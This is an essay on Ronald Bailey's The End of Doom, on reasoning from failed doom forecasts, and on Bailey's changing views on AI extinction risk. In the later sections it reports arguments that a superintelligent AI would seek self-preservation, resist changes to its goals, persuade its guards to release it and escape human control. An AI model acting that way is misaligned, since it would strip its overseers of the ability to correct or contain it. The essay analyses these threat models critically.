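# Ronald Bailey's The End of Doom and the argument from failed doom forecasts

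## What The End of Doom argues and how its examples hold up

Ronald Bailey is an American journalist and the science correspondent of *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that he joined in 1997. St. Martin's Press published his book *The End of Doom: Environmental Renewal in the Twenty-first Century* in July 2015. The book reviews about five decades of environmental doom forecasts, which are public predictions that a named cause will bring mass death, social collapse or human extinction. The Cato Institute's notice for a launch event, titled *The End of Doom*, says these forecasts have been "universally" proven wrong. Bailey's own text is a little more careful, saying that the forecasters have "consistently" been wrong and their opponents "nearly always" right.

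The form of the argument matters well beyond environmental policy, because anyone who hears a new doom forecast and cannot check it directly can ask how earlier ones turned out. The share that came true is a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. The comparable cases make up the reference class, and a different class can give a different base rate. If the class contains forty forecasts of famine and collapse and none came true, the starting estimate for the forty-first is low. How low depends on how the failed forecasts are counted, which is difficult because they don't all fail for the same reason. Some are false alarms, meaning that the danger was not real. But a forecast can also miss because people averted a real danger, or seem to have missed because its date has not arrived.

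### From Ecoscam to The End of Doom

Bailey at first expected a bleak future. He had read Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides, the biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Using Our Heads*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, Bailey (2015) recalls that two decades later he noticed that civilization had not collapsed and that people were living longer. He was then a staff writer at *Forbes*, so he asked the forecasters what had happened. Ehrlich told him that he had only got the timing wrong and that the famines would come between 2000 and 2010. Jay Forrester, the MIT professor behind the computer modelling, conceded that *The Limits to Growth* had overemphasized material resources.

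That reporting led to *Ecoscam* (1993), which attacked the forecasters as false prophets. It got some rough reviews, including one from Kirkus Reviews, which objected that without scientists speaking out there would probably be no pollution laws or unleaded gasoline. *The End of Doom* argues the same thesis with twenty-two more years of data and one large change in Bailey's views, on global warming.

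Bailey's *The End of Doom* has one chapter each on population, resources, the precautionary principle, cancer, genetically modified crops, climate and species loss, but none on AI. The most closely related passage that reviewers mention is about self-driving cars, which Bailey expects to shrink the world's vehicle fleet. He applied a similar record of failed forecasts to AI only later, most directly in a 2023 article against a proposed pause in AI development.

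Bailey's case on population rests on falling fertility. In *Venessa Hughes of Buffalo, NY Hates The End of Doom*, a reply to a reviewer, he says fertility fell from 5 children per woman in 1970 to around 2.4 in 2015, and he credits longer lives, schooling, contraception and city life. He argues that farm yields are rising so fast that farmers will give up at least 146 million hectares by 2060, two and a half times the area of France. The cancer chapter disputes Carson's fear that synthetic chemicals would cause an epidemic. Age-adjusted cancer incidence in the United States had been falling for nearly two decades, and the American Cancer Society attributed about 4 percent of cancer deaths to workplace exposure and 2 percent to environmental pollutants.

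Bailey's chapter on the precautionary principle is the one that applies most easily to other technologies. Under this principle, people should hold back a new technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Bailey summarizes it as "never do anything for the first time". In passages that Lusk quotes in *End of Doom*, Bailey objects that people learn by trial and error, so demanding trials without errors stops the learning. Holding back also leaves existing hazards in place. His main example is genetically modified crops. Activists fight Golden Rice, a variety engineered to supply vitamin A, while vitamin A deficiency kills at least 1.9 million people a year, according to figures in Darwall's *Against the Dogmatists, a Review of The End of Doom*.

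### Why Bailey thinks the forecasts failed

Bailey's main explanation is economic. Deer that overgraze a meadow starve, but when people run short of something, its price goes up, so buyers use less, suppliers look for new deposits, and inventors look for substitutes. He cites the researcher Vaclav Smil's estimate that a dollar's worth of American output took about 10 ounces of material in 1920 and takes about 2.5 ounces now.

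The same reasoning explains why tables of remaining reserves are misleading. In written testimony to Congress, Bailey (2004) compared mining companies to a householder who does not stock a lifetime of groceries. Companies look for new ore when their known reserves run down, so those reserves always look short. For example, he listed known gold reserves as enough for 16 years at the 2004 rate of mining, which would have lasted until 2020, but companies are still mining gold.

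Bailey makes one big exception for things that nobody owns, such as the air and the open sea, because prices only work on things that somebody owns. He calls these open-access commons and says that almost every real environmental problem occurs in one. The thinning of the ozone layer was such a problem, and even in *Ecoscam* he agreed that it needed an international treaty to phase out the refrigerants responsible. By 2013 French researchers were reporting a recovery over Antarctica, so the ozone danger counts as averted.

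Bailey's other explanation is that the forecasters were promoting an ideology in which nature is good and humanity is bad, and that frightening people is a way to win power over the economy. This is the weaker half of the book. Sierra Club's *Does "The End of Doom" Have the Solution to Climate Change?* called it shallow, and even if it were true of every forecaster, it would not make any forecast false. To his credit, Bailey also tells readers to be sceptical of him because of his own values. He cites Yale research on how people's values shape the risks they believe in, and places himself among the individualists, who tend to doubt environmental risks.

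### The bet of 1980

A famous wager tested the price argument. In 1980 Julian Simon, an economist who thought human ingenuity the most important resource, publicly challenged Ehrlich to choose raw materials whose prices, adjusted for inflation, would rise over ten years, as they should if the materials were getting scarcer. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, and they chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* reports that Simon first proposed a stake of $10,000 and then cut it to $1,000. The loser would pay the change in the price of the basket. By 1990 all five metals had become cheaper, and Simon received $576.07. The basket had lost about 58 percent of its real value, while the world's population had grown by more than 800 million. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) attributes the fall in prices mainly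 to better technology.

Simon won fairly, but he was lucky in the decade the bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, followed the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the possible bets. In their working paper, they have him winning "by a wide margin". Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that a resource's price shows how scarce it is relative to other resources but is a poor guide to how much of it is left in the ground.

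The bet is weak evidence for Simon's theory, and people who cite it as proof are relying on a single ten-year period. But that doesn't support Ehrlich's prediction of collapse. Industrial society kept growing through all those decades of rising metal prices, and a higher price for tin is far less serious than mass starvation.

### Four forecasts against their wording

Ehrlich's famine forecast is the easiest to grade. He wrote in *The Population Bomb*, as quoted by the Cato Institute, that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" despite any crash programs. Reason's *Earth Day, Then and Now* (2000) quotes him telling a magazine in 1970 that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next ten years. Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people. By 2000 food production per person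 had risen 26 percent. Bailey counted 800 million malnourished people that year. United Nations agencies put the number of hungry people in 2024 at about 670 million, although the population had grown by a third since 2000. The forecast failed, and so did Ehrlich's revised date of 2000 to 2010.

Bailey credits the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops such as Norman Borlaug's wheat, with holding off the famines Ehrlich predicted. If so, the danger was real and people averted it. Ehrlich was still wrong, since he had ruled out any rescue, but his warning would not count as a false alarm, which weakens Bailey's case. In *Have We Finally Reached Peak Environmental Doom?*, a review of the book in the same forum as Easterbrook (2015), the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. says he thinks the rescue story is a myth. He says President Lyndon Johnson talked up an Indian famine to get food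 aid through a sceptical Congress. He also cites a 2003 analysis concluding that, without the Green Revolution, trade patterns would have been different but there would probably have been no world food crisis. Bailey replied that India's wheat harvest jumped 45 percent in 1968. Pielke's version supports the base-rate argument better than Bailey's does, because it makes Ehrlich's warning a false alarm.

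S. Dillon Ripley's forecast about species failed. According to a magazine article by Senator Gaylord Nelson, Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, believed in 1970 that 75 to 80 percent of all animal species would be extinct within 25 years. Bailey gave this second-hand source in 2000 but left it out of his 2004 testimony. By 1994 the World Conservation Union had recorded 258 animal and 368 insect extinctions since 1600, and its current list has about 900 extinctions of all kinds since 1500. Recorded extinctions are a minimum, because species can vanish before anyone describes them, but nobody could have overlooked the loss of three-quarters of animal species. Milder forecasts for 2000 also failed. The biologist Thomas Lovejoy had predicted the loss of roughly a fifth of the world's species, but *Termination of Species* quotes the fish biologist Kirk Winemiller as "reasonably certain"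 that this had not happened. Other warnings cannot be judged yet. Bailey cites one from the Center for Biological Diversity that 30 to 50 percent of species may be heading for extinction by mid-century, and in 2019 the United Nations-backed scientific panel on biodiversity estimated that about a million species were under threat.

Bailey misattributed and misdated a related forecast, which shows how easily such a tally goes wrong. For years he quoted Paul and Anne Ehrlich as predicting in 1975 that most tropical rainforest would be gone within thirty years or so, and in 2004 he told Congress that 29 of those years had passed with nowhere near that loss. After the 2015 book went to press, he found that the botanist Peter Raven had written the words in 1994. Bailey corrected the name and pointed out that rainforest area had shrunk by only about 9 percent between 1990 and 2010. But the corrected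 date also means that only ten of the forecast's thirty years had passed when he told Congress it had failed. The thirty years ended around 2024, and the forecast was badly wrong about the forests.

The record of peak oil forecasts is more mixed. The Princeton geologist Kenneth Deffeyes said that world production had peaked on Thanksgiving Day 2005 and that "war, famine, pestilence and death" would follow. He was wrong, as output rose from 85 million barrels a day that year to 93 million in 2014 and has since passed 100 million. The older theory behind his claim, from the geologist M. King Hubbert, was partly right. Hubbert predicted in the 1950s that American output would peak around 1970, and it did, but fracking carried it to new highs some fifty years later. The German group Energy Watch forecast that world supply would fall by half by 2030. That date has not quite arrived, but only an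 extraordinary collapse in supply would now make this forecast correct.

The central claim of *The Limits to Growth* was conditional: if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. In the standard computer run, population and industry turn down during the twenty-first century, so the main scenario is not yet due. Other runs, with different policies, avoid the collapse. Bailey's recollection that such books foretold a crash "well before the year 2000" does not fit this one. Bailey told Congress that the book projected the exhaustion of known supplies of oil, copper, gold and other resources by 1992. One column of the table he had in mind divides the reserves known around 1970 by a growing rate of use. The next column repeats the calculation with five times the reserves, which gives a date around 2020 for oil and copper. Read as forecasts, both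 columns have failed.

### Reviewers, and Bailey's own forecasts

Reviewers split over the book much as the Yale research would suggest. Darwall, who had written a critical history of the global warming debate, found the prose reasonable and the climate chapter as balanced as any account he knew. Easterbrook called Bailey's choice of research "fastidious and convincing" but thought he spent too long on long-settled arguments from the 1960s and 1970s. Venessa Hughes, in *Library Journal*, accused Bailey of a vendetta against Carson, thought he was writing for wealthy Westerners, and recommended the book to right-leaning readers. Bailey answered her line by line, with jokes, and asked what data on oil production she would have preferred. The Sierra Club reviewer liked the good news about cities but suspected Bailey of "ignoring a whole lot of bad".

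When Pielke complained that the whole debate was stale, Bailey replied that he differed from the Malthusians in one big way: "My predictions have consistently proven right and theirs wrong." His predictions have not been consistently right. In 2000 he expected world population to peak at around 8 billion in 2040, and in 2004 he lowered the peak to about 7.5 billion. The population passed 8 billion in November 2022 and is still growing, and the United Nations now expects a peak of over 10 billion in the 2080s. His Earth Day article also predicted that metals would be cheaper in 2030 than in 2000. Copper cost about $1,800 a tonne in 2000 and has mostly cost more than $8,000 since 2021, which is more than double the 2000 price after inflation. He did much better on energy. In 2015 he thought clean power could undercut fossil fuels within four decades, and new solar and wind plants already do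 so in most of the world. His errors are small compared with Ehrlich's, but they show that he was not reliable on specifics, even though he was right that there would be no catastrophe.

### The warning Bailey dismissed

His worst mistake was about global warming. He doubted it in print from 1989, and the climate chapter of *Ecoscam* relied on satellite readings that showed warming of 0.06°C per decade, a fifth of what the United Nations climate panel had projected. In 2002 he edited *Global Warming and Other Eco-Myths*, with a subtitle accusing environmentalists of using "false science to scare us to death". John Christy, one of the two scientists who produced the satellite record, wrote the climate chapter. He reported the same 0.06°C and concluded that "no global warming disaster is looming".

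Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, described another bet, for $100, between the climate scientist James Hansen and a sceptic named Ellsaesser about record temperatures. Hansen won within six months, when 1990 came out hottest on all three measures, a few months after Simon collected from Ehrlich. Meadows reported that Ellsaesser did not change his mind and thought Hansen had "lucked out".

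Bailey changed his mind about global warming in August 2005. A paper in *Science* showed that Christy and his colleague Roy Spencer had not properly corrected for the drift of their satellites, which put a false cooling into the data. Bailey's Reason column of the same day, *We're All Global Warmers Now*, gave the corrected satellite trend as 0.123°C per decade according to Christy and Spencer, and 0.193°C according to the team that found the error. Thermometers on the ground showed 0.15°C. He wrote that anyone still denying the warming "ought to hang it up". At first he leaned towards the low end of the projections. A year later, in Reason's *Confessions of an Alleged ExxonMobil Whore*, he pointed to shrinking Arctic ice and growing Siberian lakes and wrote that warming "could well be a significant problem".

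He explained the long delay in the same column. He had trusted measurements over computer models, and those measurements were wrong. He had also hoped that warming would prove minor, because he disliked what governments might do about it. In *Bailey's mea culpa*, the environmental magazine Grist faulted him for putting his own judgment above the climate panel's, but called the admission admirable and rare. He lost some support among his allies, especially once he came out for a carbon tax. By April 2015, in Reason's *What Evidence Would Persuade You That Man-Made Climate Change Is Real?*, he was treating uncertainty as a reason for concern, since nobody could say whether a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring 1.5°C of warming or 6°C. He has never accepted the apocalyptic forecasts, and how bad warming will get is still an open question, but there is no doubt that the planet is warming.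 The "pause" in surface temperatures that his book discusses ended about when the book came out, and 2024 was roughly 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century.

In an interview for America's Future's *I Want to Believe?* (2008), Bailey gave another reason for doubting global warming. He said he had probably discounted evidence he did not like, and had justified this to himself by thinking that environmentalists had been wrong so many times before, so "why should I trust them this time?" This is the base-rate argument of *The End of Doom*, and it misled him on global warming for about sixteen years. His reference class was everything environmentalists had warned about, so it grouped the climate with copper and wheat. His own theory of commons should have led him to separate them, since nobody owns the atmosphere and no price rises as it fills with carbon dioxide. A correction for satellite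 drift finally changed his mind, and the environmentalists' record had no bearing on that correction.

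## What Bailey has written about AI, 2007 to 2026

Bailey was slow to use the record of failed forecasts against warnings about AI. When he began reporting on the subject in 2007, he had been collecting failed environmental forecasts for more than fifteen years, but he took AI researchers' fears seriously. He seems not to have grouped their warnings with Ehrlich's until 2023.

### San Francisco and Oxford, 2007 and 2008

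In September 2007 about 600 people met in San Francisco for the second Singularity Summit. The singularity is the point at which machines become more intelligent than people, after which nobody can foresee what happens. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, organized the summit. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, whose chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans.

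*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey 2007) mostly reported the speakers' views. Yudkowsky described the intelligence explosion, an idea he traced to the mathematician I. J. Good. An AI that can improve its own intelligence gets better at improving it, and this feedback could make it superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that such an AI would seek efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. Bailey wrote that if Omohundro was right, there were "good reasons to doubt" that it would be friendly to people, who are less than perfectly efficient. Another speaker, Peter Voss, said AIs would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five. Bailey repeated this forecast without objection, and it turned out to be wrong.

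Bailey disagreed with Charles Harper of the Templeton Foundation, who described a "dilemma of power" in which science creates new powers faster than cultures learn to use them well. Bailey answered that modern history "strongly suggests that Harper's claim is wrong", because more people than ever were rich, educated and free, and violence per head had fallen. He added that governments using fairly crude technologies killed most of the 262 million people who died by violence in the twentieth century.

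Despite this good record, Bailey thought it reasonable to ask whether super-smart AIs were too dangerous to unleash. Bill Joy, formerly chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up building them. James Hughes, a bioethicist, suggested that perhaps only governments should own them, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey replied that governments can be dangerous too, and that nobody could permanently stop ill-intentioned people from building AIs in secret. If so, he concluded, everyone should support the Singularity Institute's efforts to build a friendly AI first. That recommendation only makes sense if an unfriendly AI is a serious possibility.

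The following year he went to Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks. The Future of Humanity Institute, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hosted the conference and paid Bailey's travel expenses, as he disclosed. His first dispatch for Reason, *TEOTWAWKI!* (short for "the end of the world as we know it"), opened with religious doomsday prophecies. It also previewed a talk by Steve Rayner, who directed another Oxford institute, on how much modern doomsaying has in common with older superstitions, so Bailey already knew the sceptical case.

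Bailey used the argument from failed forecasts against the keynote speaker, the environmentalist Sir Crispin Tickell. Tickell had warned of overpopulation and water wars, and mentioned that Ehrlich admitted in his new book to getting the timing of the population bomb wrong. In Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Bailey writes that he told Tickell that Ehrlich had given him the same excuse in 1990, and that Tickell then suddenly remembered an urgent appointment.

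Bailey treated the AI talks differently. In his closing dispatch for Reason, *The End of Humanity*, he reported that a full nuclear war would kill 105 to 230 million Americans immediately, but that the presenters did not count it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They did count self-improving AI and nanotechnology. (The experts may not have all agreed, since on the opening night Bostrom had named nuclear war among the biggest risks.) Yudkowsky told the audience that an AI running a million times faster than a brain could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He expected no final battle and no place to hide. People would also be unable to learn from their mistakes, because they would get only one chance to make the AI friendly.

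Bailey gave no verdict on any of that. He called Yudkowsky's request for more mathematical research on friendly AI "somewhat self-serving". He ended with the historian Arnold Toynbee's remark that humanity had better prospects when it was defenceless against tigers than now, when it is defenceless against itself. "I don't think that's right," Bailey wrote, "but it's worth thinking about."

### Two favourable reviews in 2014

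Bailey went further in 2014, when he reviewed two books on AI as a threat to human survival and praised both. James Barrat, a documentary maker, argued in *Our Final Invention* that an AI of human-level intelligence would improve itself until it was vastly smarter than people, and would then probably destroy them, either because it saw them as a threat or because it wanted to use their atoms. In *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, published in Reason, Bailey called the book "terrific". He thought Barrat made a strong case that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades. He also found convincing Barrat's argument that if people tried to keep a superintelligence off every network, it would talk its guards into letting it out.

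He also agreed with Barrat that Joy's proposal to abandon whole fields of research was infeasible, because rogue regimes and criminals would continue the work in secret despite a ban. Bailey thought the most hopeful outcome was for people to merge gradually with their machines, though he reported Barrat's reply that an independent superintelligence would emerge first.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a more careful book, and Bailey's review of it in the December 2014 issue of Reason, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, follows its argument closely. Bostrom argued that an AI would resist attempts to change its final goals once it was running, so its makers must solve the control problem before they turn it on. They could confine it, but it would probably escape. They could also give it good goals, but that is harder than it sounds. For example, an AI told to maximize human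 pleasure might fill vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and dose them continually with drugs. Bostrom preferred to instruct the AI to do what people would have wanted if they had thought long and hard about it. He wanted research to go slowly, within a worldwide collaboration, so that no country or company would race ahead.

Bailey thought Bostrom was too quick to dismiss links between brains and computers. He doubted that everyone would adopt Bostrom's principle of developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, "given current international and commercial rivalries". But he agreed with Bostrom on the main question. He wrote that Bostrom was "most likely right" that people could not turn off a superintelligence or change its goals once it existed. He also thought Bostrom made a strong case that working to ensure humanity's survival after the intelligence explosion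 was "the essential task of our age".

Bailey made these strong statements shortly before he published *The End of Doom*. He accepted the part of the argument that says people could not correct a mistake afterwards, which makes AI unlike a famine or an oil shortage. He did not say that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and he gave no odds of his own.

### Trial and error, 2015

Bailey's writing on technology in 2015 was much more cheerful. In a Reason column called "Let Slip the Robots of War", he suggested that autonomous weapons might behave more morally than human soldiers. His more important Reason piece that year, "Riding the Techstorm", reviewed *A Dangerous Master* by the Yale bioethicist Wendell Wallach. Wallach feared that new technologies would soon slip out of control and wanted coordinating committees to oversee each field. Bailey, who said he felt "future glee",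 disagreed on historical grounds. Electricity, cars, vaccines and pesticides all carried risks, he argued, but the people who live with them have longer and healthier lives than their ancestors did. The review mentions AI only briefly, as a possible cause of unemployment.

His best example was the ozone layer. He argued that nobody foresaw that spray cans would damage it, so no committee would have stopped them in advance. Countries banned the chemicals once they knew of the harm, and for Bailey progress works this way, with people trying things and then fixing the problems that arise. He blamed hydrofluorocarbons, but the damage came from chlorofluorocarbons, which hydrofluorocarbons later replaced. More importantly, he left out how people found the problem. Two chemists predicted the damage from theory in 1974, eleven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and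 the United States had banned most of these spray cans by the end of 1978. So the correction began with a forecast, and it also worked because the damage was gradual and the ozone layer could recover. Less than a year earlier, Bailey had agreed that a superintelligence would probably leave no such second chance, but he did not ask how far his argument for trial and error applied to superintelligence.

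### Don't "Pause" A.I. Research, 2023

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yudkowsky thought this too weak and called for a complete shutdown, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

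Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, answered them with the record. People are "terrible at foresight—especially apocalyptic foresight", he began, and he gave four cases:

- The philosopher Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war.
- Ehrlich forecast mass famine for the 1970s.
- Ripley forecast the loss of most animal species before 2000.
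- The petroleum geologist Colin Campbell predicted in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022, bringing war, starvation and "possibly even the extinction of homo sapiens".

Bailey drew the mild conclusion that "A.I. fears should be taken with a grain of salt". He did not say that the fears were false or how much to discount them. His sample is small, and he chose it for its failures. Only Russell and Campbell discussed human extinction, and Russell gave odds, which are harder to prove wrong than a flat prediction. The list also omits warnings that proved correct, such as the one about global warming that Bailey had once dismissed.

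His next argument does not depend on anyone's record. The signatories wanted laboratories to develop powerful AI "only once we are confident" that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Bailey said this amounted to demanding nearly perfect foresight, which people lack. This is his old objection to the precautionary principle, and it has some force, since nobody can list every effect of a new technology beforehand. But the signatories asked for confidence, which requires less than perfect foresight, and engineers routinely have to show that a bridge or a reactor is safe before anyone uses it. Poor foresight also keeps people from reliably predicting that a technology will be safe, and Bailey's own ozone example involved a harm that nobody saw coming.

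Bailey recommended trial and error instead of a pause. He quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wanted to release less powerful versions first and learn from them, to minimize "one shot to get it right" situations. Bailey thought OpenAI was "properly following the usual path" to new technology, whereas getting it right in one shot would take superhuman foresight. Yudkowsky would agree that it would take such foresight, which is why he was afraid. He and Bostrom thought people would get only one attempt, because a superintelligence that went wrong would not let anyone fix it. Altman's plan addresses this worry only if the faults of weak systems are enough like those of strong ones for people to learn the lesson in time, and Bailey did not argue that they are.

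He did concede that some of the signatories were "serious people" and that the new models could manipulate users and "even contemplate their own liberation". He also mentioned the warning that a superintelligence could escape human control, but answered that GPT-4 was not one, since it could only reason about a topic when someone prompted it. Microsoft researchers had seen "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, but they too thought a complete version was a long way off. This part of the case was sound in 2023, but it concerned only one model, and Bailey himself asked whether software might get there one day.

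Bailey ended by quoting Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson accepted that future AIs might fail in new ways and that people might then want new controls. But he saw no point in designing the controls before anyone knew much about the failures, so "now is not the time to regulate A.I." Bailey added, "He's right." The advice is sensible if the first failures are noticeable and small enough to survive. Hanson acknowledged that one could imagine scenarios in which today was the only day to prevent Armageddon, but he called them crazy.

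### What changed between 2014 and 2023

Much of the 2023 article is compatible with the 2014 reviews. Bailey had never supported a ban. He rejected one in 2007 and again in 2014, when he already believed that a superintelligence would be beyond human control. He could consistently think that GPT-4 was harmless, that a moratorium would fail, and that a true superintelligence would be the most dangerous thing anyone had ever built. Hanson's advice was about regulation, so Bailey could follow it and still want researchers to work on friendly AI.

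But his reasons for opposing a ban had changed. He had earlier argued that secret projects would get around one, which is a reason to solve the safety problem quickly. In 2023 he argued that a pause required impossible foresight and that people who forecast doom are usually wrong, so readers should worry less. He did not mention the survival work he had once called the essential task of the age. He attributed the fear of losing control to Yudkowsky and "some transhumanist thinkers" without telling readers that he had once thought it most likely right.

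The record of failed forecasts doesn't explain the shift, because the forecasts by Russell, Ehrlich and Ripley had all failed long before 2014. Only Campbell's forecast date fell between the reviews and the article, and Bailey had already been dismissing peak oil for years.

He never explained the change, although he had explained his change of mind about global warming. In the 2023 article he did not mention his reviews of Barrat and Bostrom, or say where their arguments failed. Plausibly, he changed his view because the proposed remedy had changed. In 2007 Yudkowsky's institute wanted support for research, which a libertarian could easily accept, but by 2023 he and the signatories wanted governments to stop companies' work on AI. Bailey's dislike of government action may have influenced his judgment of AI, as he admitted it had on global warming, though he has not confirmed this.

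### Since 2023

Bailey does not appear to have published anything on the extinction risk from AI since his 2023 article. In the summer of 2026, that article was still his latest piece on Reason's *Doom* page, and the only one there about AI. In January 2025 he wrote about whether DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model, challenged American supremacy, according to the summary on Reason's *Machine Learning* page.

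Other people have written Reason's recent articles on AI doom. In January 2026, Neil Chilson reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. He argued that the book's definition of intelligence conflates predicting the world with steering it, so that any intelligent system counts as dangerous from the start. He did not rely on failed forecasts. In September 2026, Robby Soave wrote *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop*. Two weeks later, Steven Greenhut wrote *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?*, in which he advised readers not to build a bunker yet.

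Bailey returned to population in 2026. When Ehrlich died that March, Bailey called him "never right but never in doubt". In Reason's *Human extinction scheduled for…huh, how about that?* (2026), he celebrated the passing of Friday, November 13, 2026, the doomsday that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated in *Science* in 1960. They saw that the world's population was doubling in less and less time, and extending that trend made the population infinite on that date. Bailey pointed out that richer and healthier people chose to have fewer children. He also blamed such forecasts for encouraging China's one-child policy and forced sterilization in India.

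Von Foerster's forecast is the closest in form to the intelligence explosion of all the failed forecasts Bailey has written about, since both assume growth that keeps speeding up. It is a better comparison for AI than forecasts of famine or tin prices, and a fair reason to distrust anyone who extends a steep curve without asking what might flatten it. But population growth slowed for a reason particular to people, who can decide to have smaller families, and something else would have to slow an AI that improves itself.

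## What past false alarms can show about AI: the dispute of 2023 to 2025

Bailey's 2023 list of failed forecasts was one of many versions of this argument. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said she was not worried about extinction from AI because everything from trains to electricity was "considered the end of the world at some ...".

That form of the argument is easy to dismiss, since the safety of trains has no bearing on the safety of AI. A better version is about the people who give the warnings. Most of us cannot check a technical argument about superintelligence, so we judge it partly by how reliable such arguments have been. For decades, educated and sincere people have predicted catastrophes that did not come. They evidently often raise the alarm when there is little to fear, perhaps because it is easier to extend a trend than to imagine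 what will stop it. AI researchers may well do the same. If so, their warning is weak evidence and should change a listener's estimate of the risk only slightly.

This reasoning is sound, but how far it should lower anyone's estimate depends on which past warnings are comparable and how often people warn of dangers that are not real.

### Which warnings to count

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If s out of n past warnings came true, the next one's chance of coming true is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose someone collects forty doom forecasts of every kind, none of which came true. The rule gives 1/42, or 2.4 percent. Someone else counts only warnings that a new technology could kill everyone, and finds three, also unfulfilled. The rule now gives 1/5, or 20 percent. The second estimate is about eight times the first, although both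 people drew on the same history.

Neither number is very reliable. Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, so it gives 50 percent when there are no cases, and three cases are too few to move the estimate far from there. The 2.4 percent figure assumes that the forty forecasts are independent, but many of Bailey's examples rest on one theory, that population and industry would outgrow a fixed stock of resources. If that theory was wrong, those forecasts would all fail together, so they may amount to only a few separate cases.

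The wide class also mixes very different predictions. Ehrlich forecast famine, and most of the peak oil writers forecast war and economic collapse, which are disasters that leave survivors. Guo's examples are milder. Some Victorian doctors thought the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers wanted overhead wires buried after a lineman died on them in public in 1889. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer match. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But physicists had studied that question and agreed the machine was safe, whereas some of the most cited AI researchers are among those warning about AI.

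Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that plenty of forecasts of mass death have come true. He mentions the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS, but does not say who foresaw them. If ten of the forty warnings in the illustration had come true, Laplace's rule would give a 26 percent chance that the next one would too.

A sensible way to decide whether a new forecast belongs with the earlier ones is to ask why those failed and whether the same cause would operate again. Bailey's explanation was that shortages raise prices, which change what people do. That is a good reason to group a new forecast of copper shortages with the old ones, but it doesn't apply to forecasts of doom from AI, which don't predict a shortage.

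### How much a warning can tell

Another illustrative calculation shows how reliable warnings might be. Suppose 1 percent of new technologies are mortally dangerous. This is the prior, the probability given to a claim before considering a piece of evidence. Suppose also that people raise the alarm about 90 percent of the dangerous technologies and 30 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 10 would be dangerous, and 9 of those would attract warnings. So would 297 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 306 warnings would then be correct, so the posterior, the probability of danger after a warning, is about 2.9 percent.

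In this example, a warning nearly triples the probability of danger, even though 97 percent of warnings are false. We should expect a long run of failures even from people worth hearing. With these numbers, forty warnings in a row have about a 30 percent chance of all being wrong.

If people are just as likely to warn about safe technologies as about dangerous ones, a warning carries no information and the probability stays at 1 percent. A poor record can at most make a warning worthless. The warning would be evidence of safety only if people were less likely to warn about dangerous technologies than about safe ones, and nobody has shown that they are. A listener who ignores the warning still needs a prior, and has to get it from what is known about AI itself.

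A list of failed forecasts is not enough to estimate either percentage in the example. Estimating both would also require counting the safe technologies that nobody feared and the real dangers, including those that arrived without warning.

### Coffee, halibut and 88 alleged false alarms

Alexander's 2024 post discussed a Twitter thread about how people had once been afraid of coffee. He parodied its reasoning by arguing that because somebody once wrongly thought halibut was not a fish, AI is also a kind of fish. Then he looked for a charitable reading. The coffee story could show that alarmists are sometimes wrong, but nobody doubts that. It could remind readers of other needless panics, but they might equally remember tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little. The reminder helps only if needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and he did not think anyone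 had established that.

He also considered whether the story might count as a sample, which depends on how the person found it. Anyone who looks for a failed warning will find one, whatever proportion of warnings fail, so we learn almost nothing from it. We would learn a little from a warning picked at random. Alexander admitted that people on his own side do the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander thought this story was not obviously better as evidence that superintelligence is possible than the coffee story was as evidence for its own conclusion.

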